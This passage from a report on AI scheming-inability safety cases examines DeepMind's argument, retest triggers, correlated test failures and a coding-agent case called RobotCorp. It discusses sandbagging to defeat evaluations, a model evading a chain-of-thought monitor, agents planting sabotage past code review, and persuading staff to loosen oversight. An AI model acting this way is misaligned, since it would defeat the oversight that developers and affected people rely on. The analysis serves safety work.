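All these changes can happen much faster than a training run, and the people who make them may never have seen the safety case. DeepMind listed improvements in scaffolding among the reasons its low scores might understate what its models can do. Google also tries to test its models with the scaffolding and computing power that people are likely to use. That helps with tools the testers can foresee, but an engineer may later build one they did not expect.

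### How long a claim should stay valid

DeepMind's claim covered immediate successors within four months. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a reason for extending results to later models. Google sets an alert threshold some way below each critical capability level. If a model stays under that threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay under the critical level.

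This reasoning depends on how fast the capability grows. Suppose that a test score doubles every d months. If the score is now s and the dangerous level is t, the model will reach that level after:

d × log₂(t / s) months

If the score is 5% and the dangerous level is 20%, the score can double twice before reaching that level. A four-month limit is safe only if each doubling takes at least two months. The rise from 2.0% to 20.6% in OpenAI's experimental run was more than three doublings. The ability to recognise tests may grow at a different rate from the ability to solve DeepMind's tasks, but the result is a reason to tie retests to training runs as well as to dates. The calculation also needs a value for t, which nobody has established for situational awareness.

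Under its current framework, Google compares each newly trained version of a model with the last version it fully assessed, using features such as size and results on general benchmarks. If the new version is materially more capable, and the gain could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk, the company does another assessment before releasing it.

This is better than a date alone, but it leaves gaps. A model could become much more aware of its situation while its general benchmark results improved only slightly. The rule applies to new versions of a model, so giving an old version a new tool might not trigger it. The framework defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, while the joint level for stealth and situational awareness is a "tracked" level. Google can run its early warning tests for that level more often if progress is fast, but it has not published a score that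 would require it to do so.

Barrett and colleagues want a safety case to specify the conditions that would end it. These should include updates to the model, jumps in its capabilities, changes in its deployment and new information about threats. They also want the developer to collect reports of odd behaviour and near misses and use them to revise its estimate of the risk. Otherwise, they warn, even a well-built case "degrades silently". They do not propose particular numbers, but triggers for the four precursors might look like this:

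| Precursor | Illustrative trigger for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | A copy trained to persist keeps to a task twice as long as at the last test |
| Situational awareness | The rate at which checkpoints recognise tests doubles |
| Stealth | Reviewers and monitors catch noticeably fewer planted flaws |
| Opaque multi-step reasoning | Calculated depth rises by half, or the model gains an opaque memory |

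### Architecture and behaviour as triggers

Depth depends only on a model's design, so a developer can apply a trigger based on architecture before training begins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published a program that calculates an upper bound on a design's depth in a few seconds. Its bounds for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, but a hand calculation can take hours.

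Interpreting the result still takes some judgement, because two recent open models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have unusually high depth for their number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a real concern for Kimi-K3, but they attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth to a flaw in their definition, which counts long chains of very small calculations.

Outsiders may not see the change at all. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the concern about Astra's architecture to an article in *The Information*, which appeared two days before OpenAI published the model's system card. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the paper by Sheffield and colleagues, said that if the article was right, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* (Kahn,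 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

His assurance that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's still allows for a large change, as Sheffield and colleagues point out. If OpenAI's models just before Astra were somewhat shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Sheffield and colleagues propose that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, which would let outsiders follow the trend without learning the design.

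Behavioural triggers cover all four precursors and can detect changes that don't affect the architecture. For example, OpenAI tests how often models can control their chains of thought. A rule requiring a new assessment at a rate of 10% would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, one model before the rate rose sharply to 60.9% with Astra. A rule that applied only when depth exceeded twice that of GPT-4 would not have applied even to Astra. However, the depth rule would have applied to a model with latent reasoning before the company spent anything on training.

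Behaviour is noisier than architecture, so small samples can mislead. Suppose a model mentions being tested in 2% of transcripts, and the developer will retest if the rate doubles. If the true rate is still 2%, a sample of 100 transcripts will show a rate of 4% or more about 14% of the time, compared with about 0.3% of the time for a sample of 500.

A change in architecture can also disable a behavioural trigger. If a model did more of its reasoning silently, it would mention tests less often even if it recognised them just as well. A developer who saw the rate of mentions fall from 20% to 2% might conclude that the model had become less aware. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra already succeeded in some of OpenAI's simulated attacks without writing any chain of thought, so there was no written reasoning in which it could have mentioned a test. After a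 change in architecture, the developer therefore has to re-establish what its behavioural measures can detect before relying on them.

Most of these triggers depend on information that only the developer has, including early checkpoints, training records and the model's design. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that outside assessments of training runs should become a standard part of frontier AI safety. Assessors with access to several checkpoints could measure a rise in awareness during a run, when the developer could still investigate the cause and change the training.

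## Relying on one precursor or on several

A developer who rests an inability argument on a single precursor loses the argument as soon as a retest finds that precursor. Relying on several might avoid this. Security specialists think about dishonest employees in a similar way. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority that an insider needs capability, opportunity and motivation to do harm. Someone with the skill and the wish to sabotage a system can't do it without access, so removing access is enough to prevent the sabotage.

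Google DeepMind's case applies this reasoning to stealth and situational awareness:

1. Severe harm from scheming requires both stealth and situational awareness.
2. This model lacks stealth, or it lacks situational awareness.
3. So this model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Relying on two precursors is appealing partly because fewer models should have both than have either one. Suppose that 30% of comparable models have enough stealth and 30% have enough awareness. If the two are unrelated, only 9% of models have both. But better planning and reasoning probably improve both. If the same 30% of models had both, requiring the second precursor would not rule out any more models.

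### Stealth without awareness, and awareness without stealth

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects to the "or" in line 2. It argues that a stealthy model with no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because its prompt might contain the information it needs. A model with awareness but no stealth could persuade employees to reduce oversight, or do harm openly if the people around it supported it. The paper recommends replacing the "or" with an "and", so that the developer would have to show that the model lacks both precursors and a high score on either would make the argument fail.

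A defender of DeepMind can reply that these examples attack line 1, not the step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3. If a model can do severe harm without stealth, then severe harm does not require stealth. But if it really does require both, a model that lacks either one is safe, and the "or" is correct. What the developer has to show depends on what the harm requires:

| What the harm requires | What the developer has to show |
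|---|---|
| Both stealth and awareness | The model lacks at least one of them |
| Either one | The model lacks both |
| Neither | Something else, because a model that lacks both could still do the harm |

The last row matters for coding agents. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer lets an agent work on near-production systems. The agent changes settings such as traffic limits and submits the change with a plausible summary. The change passes automated checks and code review. Later, an ordinary shift in load causes a cascading failure that affects payment processors, airlines and healthcare systems. The reviewers list the ability to write code as necessary for this, and stealth and situational awareness only as helpful. Changing "or" to "and" would not make DeepMind's argument cover such a case.

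These examples are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that scheming requires both precursors. Scheming is covert, so an agent that does harm openly, with people's support, is not scheming. The settings change could be an honest mistake rather than scheming. The case of talking employees into reducing oversight is less clear, but an agent that hid its reason for asking would be using a kind of stealth.

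The example of a stealthy model that gets its information from the prompt is more serious. The conclusion fails under either of two readings. If we say the model schemes without awareness, line 1 is false, and if we say it becomes aware when it reads the prompt, line 2 is false in deployment even if it was true in the test.

People can supply a missing precursor too. When Barrett and colleagues compared their safety case with the guidance on insiders, they noticed that harm may come from a person and an AI system working together, knowingly or not. A model with no hidden goal might have the skill and access that a malicious employee lacks. That would be misuse rather than scheming, but a precursor missing from the model may still be present when the model and the person are considered together.

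The reviewers also cite the Declare guidance, a manual for writing safety cases as claims, arguments and evidence. It discourages either-or steps because a reader often needs both parts to be confident enough in the conclusion. The defender's reply does not answer this concern because the concern is about evidence rather than logic. The reviewers found only weak support for each half of line 2. Two weak pieces of evidence can together provide strong support, but only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

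### Two tests that fail together

Suppose that a model has both precursors, and that a developer tests for each. Each test wrongly clears such a model 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, both tests are wrong 1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as sandbagging, defeats both tests 5% of the time. Each test still has an overall error rate of 10%, so it must also fail in some share r of the other cases:

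0.05 + 0.95 × r = 0.10, which gives r ≈ 0.053

Both tests are then wrong about 5.3% of the time:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The second test was supposed to reduce the risk from 10% to 1%, but it only reduces it to about 5%. A developer who measured each test's error rate separately would find 10% in both cases and would not see the difference.

Further tests hardly help if they share the same weakness. According to the reviewers, developers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion, and no known method can show this by testing behaviour alone. Nine independent tests, each with a 10% error rate, would reach that figure in theory, but with the shared cause their combined error rate would never fall below 5%.

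The calculation so far assumes that the developer wants a low score on both tests. The either-or step requires only one, and this makes errors more likely:

| How often the tests wrongly clear a model with both precursors | Independent errors | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Developer requires low scores on both tests | 1% | 5.3% |
| Developer accepts a low score on either test | 19% | 14.7% |

A developer who accepts a low score on either test gives the model two chances to be wrongly cleared, which carries nearly twice the risk of using one test alone if the errors are independent. The Declare guidance is therefore sensible advice about evidence even when the "or" is logically correct. A developer can argue that the absence of one precursor is enough and still require low scores for both before relying on that argument.

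DeepMind's tests of stealth and awareness could fail together in many ways. Barrett and colleagues list as a serious defeater the fact that both halves of the argument use the same method, inferring inability from poor results on proxy tasks. Sandbagging, clumsiness with tools, or a tendency to give up could affect both sets of tasks.

A developer can estimate the overlap by training a model to sandbag and running both tests on it. If the second test usually misses the sandbagging when the first does, it adds little. Different kinds of evidence should reduce the overlap. The reviewers note that other industries combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience, the reasons behind the design and independent assessment. For a language model, a calculation from the architecture and a test after fine-tuning are less likely to be wrong for the same reason than two sets of behavioural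 tasks are.

### When one low score supports another

Evidence about one precursor can also make tests of another more trustworthy. Balesni and colleagues suggest that if a model cannot reason about scheming even when it writes its reasoning out, it cannot decide to sandbag. Its low scores on tests of other abilities, such as hacking, are then more likely to reflect what it can do. The argument is circular, though, when the test measures an ability that sandbagging itself requires.

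Balesni and colleagues propose a map of capabilities that contains no loops. A developer also needs to map the reasons for trusting each score, and those reasons can easily be circular. The table shows the main connections among the four precursors.

| Low score for | Reason to trust it | What the reason assumes | Circular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | The model could not recognise the test | It lacks situational awareness | Yes |
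| Stealth | The model could not hide a deliberate failure | It lacks stealth | Yes |
| Situational awareness | The model could not hide a deliberate failure | It lacks stealth | Yes, if the stealth score relies on the model being unaware |
| Stealth or situational awareness | Its chain of thought shows no decision to fail | It cannot reason opaquely | No, if separate evidence shows this |
| Disguised reasoning | Its chain of thought shows no decision to fail | It cannot disguise its reasoning | Yes |
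| Any of the other three | It has no aim that failing would serve | It is not pursuing a goal of its own | No, but this is a claim about propensity |
| Long silent reasoning | Its architecture leaves no room for it | The calculation of depth is right | No |

A model with both stealth and situational awareness could fake low scores on both, and the developer would see the same results as from a model with neither. DeepMind's argument is supposed to rule out a model with both, so the developer can't use each low score as evidence that the other is real. This circularity is easy to miss because each half seems reasonable. A developer might trust the low awareness score because the model isn't stealthy enough to fake it, and trust the low stealth score because the model isn't aware enough to know when to fake it.

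To avoid the loop, the developer has to start with evidence that the model cannot influence by choosing to fail. The model's architecture comes closest to this. If it leaves no room for long silent reasoning, the developer has some reason to check the chain of thought for signs of sandbagging in the other tests. This support is limited because the model might still decide silently to fail, or disguise its reasoning in the text. Fine-tuning on correct examples is a useful second starting point because it doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning.

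Low goal-directedness is awkward to use in this way. A model that doesn't pursue any goal has no reason to sandbag, which makes its other scores more believable. But a model that makes little effort may fail tests of stealth and awareness because it gives up, so those scores are less informative about its abilities. The developer would have to train a copy to persist and test it again.

A model's inability to reason about scheming could support a test of stealth in one case, when it is used to rule out hidden stealth at the level of DeepMind's threshold. This would not be circular, because sandbagging probably takes far less stealth than that. But the developer would gain little from it, because showing that the model cannot reason about scheming already supports the conclusion that it cannot scheme. The support is more useful for a separate claim, that the model lacks the skills to do serious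 damage.

### A coding agent with a monitored chain of thought

An AI company might use an agent to write and maintain its internal code. An automated monitor reads the agent's chain of thought and actions, and engineers review the agent's changes before merging them. The company wants to argue that the agent cannot scheme.

The company could not base an inability argument on a lack of situational awareness. To do its job, the agent reads the company's code, test settings and rules for reviewing changes, and may even read the monitor's code, so the agent's work gives it most of the facts a schemer would need. The company could not rely on low goal-directedness either, because it wants an agent that finishes long tasks.

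For this deployment, the inability claim would have to rest on opaque multi-step reasoning. The company could argue that the agent cannot run a long campaign of sabotage, adapting its plan as reviewers respond, without leaving evidence in its chain of thought. This inability is useful because the monitor can check the chain of thought for that evidence. Part of the support for the claim comes from the architecture, which the agent cannot fake. The claim does not cover a single harmful change, which might take only a few steps of unwritten reasoning. It also assumes that the monitor will recognise evidence of sabotage, so the company would need to test the monitor separately.

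The agent's low stealth could support this claim. A red team would fine-tune a copy of the agent to insert flaws spread over several changes, and count how many got past the reviewers and the monitor. If the copy rarely succeeded, a long campaign would be less plausible, even if the agent did some of its planning silently. But reviewers may become less careful later, so this evidence would not be enough on its own.

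The company must also avoid making the two pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose the red team sees that the copy's chain of thought looks honest and decides that the copy isn't sandbagging. The stealth result then relies on the copy being unable to hide its reasoning. If the copy could hide it, the company would lose both pieces of evidence at once. The red team could avoid this by giving the copy worked examples of successful attacks, or by writing some of the attacks itself, though attacks written by people would test the overseers and not the agent.

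| Precursor | Role in this deployment | What would withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque multi-step reasoning | Carries the claim about long campaigns | A much deeper architecture, an opaque memory, or a test in which the agent completes a long covert task and its chain of thought gives nothing away |
| Stealth | Supports the claim | Overseers miss more of the planted flaws than a limit set in advance |
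| Situational awareness | None, because the work supplies it | Not applicable |
| Goal-directedness | None, because the company needs a persistent agent | Not applicable |

Withdrawing the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the agent failed to hide a long plan in all of 300 independent attempts, the company could be 95% confident that the agent's success rate in such tests was below about 1%. One clear success would show that the agent can hide a long plan.

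Some current models might already fail this test, since GPT-6 Astra could evade a chain-of-thought monitor for about 10,000 tokens when it had a guide to the covert task. If a company built an agent on such a model, it could at most claim inability for campaigns that require much more writing than that, and it would have to rely on monitoring the agent's actions for anything shorter.

### Why RobotCorp plans to drop its inability argument

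Barrett and colleagues, two of whom also reviewed DeepMind's case, worked through a similar example in August 2026. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which share workspaces with people. RobotCorp defines unacceptable harm as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Their case is meant to show that the chance of scheming causing such harm over three months of use is below 1 in 40,000.

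Their draft has three parts, which they call legs:

- The inability leg, adapted from DeepMind, claims that the agent cannot scheme well enough to sabotage the code.
- The code-oversight leg claims that reviews and automated checks will catch harmful code before anyone merges it.
- The physical leg claims that the robot's hardware will prevent injuries even if harmful code gets through, for example through limits on force that software cannot override.

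They expect to remove the inability leg from future versions. Of the 18 defeaters in their summary, 11 concern that leg. They also find it inconsistent to keep an argument in the case while calling it flawed elsewhere.

More fundamentally, DeepMind's argument relies on oversight inside Google, and a customer such as RobotCorp gets the model without Google's reviewers. If severe harm means losses above a billion dollars, DeepMind's threshold for harm is also far too high for most customers.

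An illustrative calculation shows how little RobotCorp would lose. Assume that the agent is misaligned, as the case does, and that the three legs fail independently. Without the inability leg, the company could meet its target if code oversight and the physical safeguards each failed 1 time in 200:

1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000

If the company were only 50% sure of the inability leg, the other two could each fail about 1 time in 141, which is only slightly easier to achieve. If it were 99% sure, the others could each fail 1 time in 20. An inability argument therefore has to be strong to save much work on safeguards.

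The code-oversight leg does not assume the agent lacks any of the four precursors. It assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read the whole codebase and the review process, and can spread an attack over any number of changes. The adversary cannot alter the system that checks its code. RobotCorp would plant attacks of this kind and measure how many its checks catch. Sandbagging matters much less here because the checks examine the code the agent writes, whatever it scored on earlier tests.

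Dropping the inability argument does not remove the problem of shared errors. The code-oversight argument works only if its protections do not fail for the same reason, and the authors list this as an open and serious defeater. They want RobotCorp to measure whether its checking tools miss the same flaws. They also worry that if the agent helps to build those tools, the tools could share blind spots and together catch no more than one would alone. RobotCorp would therefore not count any tool the agent had worked on as independent.

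The case's claim applies to a particular model version, with particular surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the case is suspended, and the agent can propose code but not merge it until RobotCorp has repeated its tests. The company from the previous example could use the same rule, so that withdrawing the inability claim would restrict its agent without shutting it down.

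RobotCorp's alternative is still only a plan: nobody has gathered the evidence for its new controls, and the authors changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for the work. They say that a genuine inability case, with no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to customers because it would hold wherever they used the model. But they doubt that developers can make one for the most capable systems, partly because of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in.
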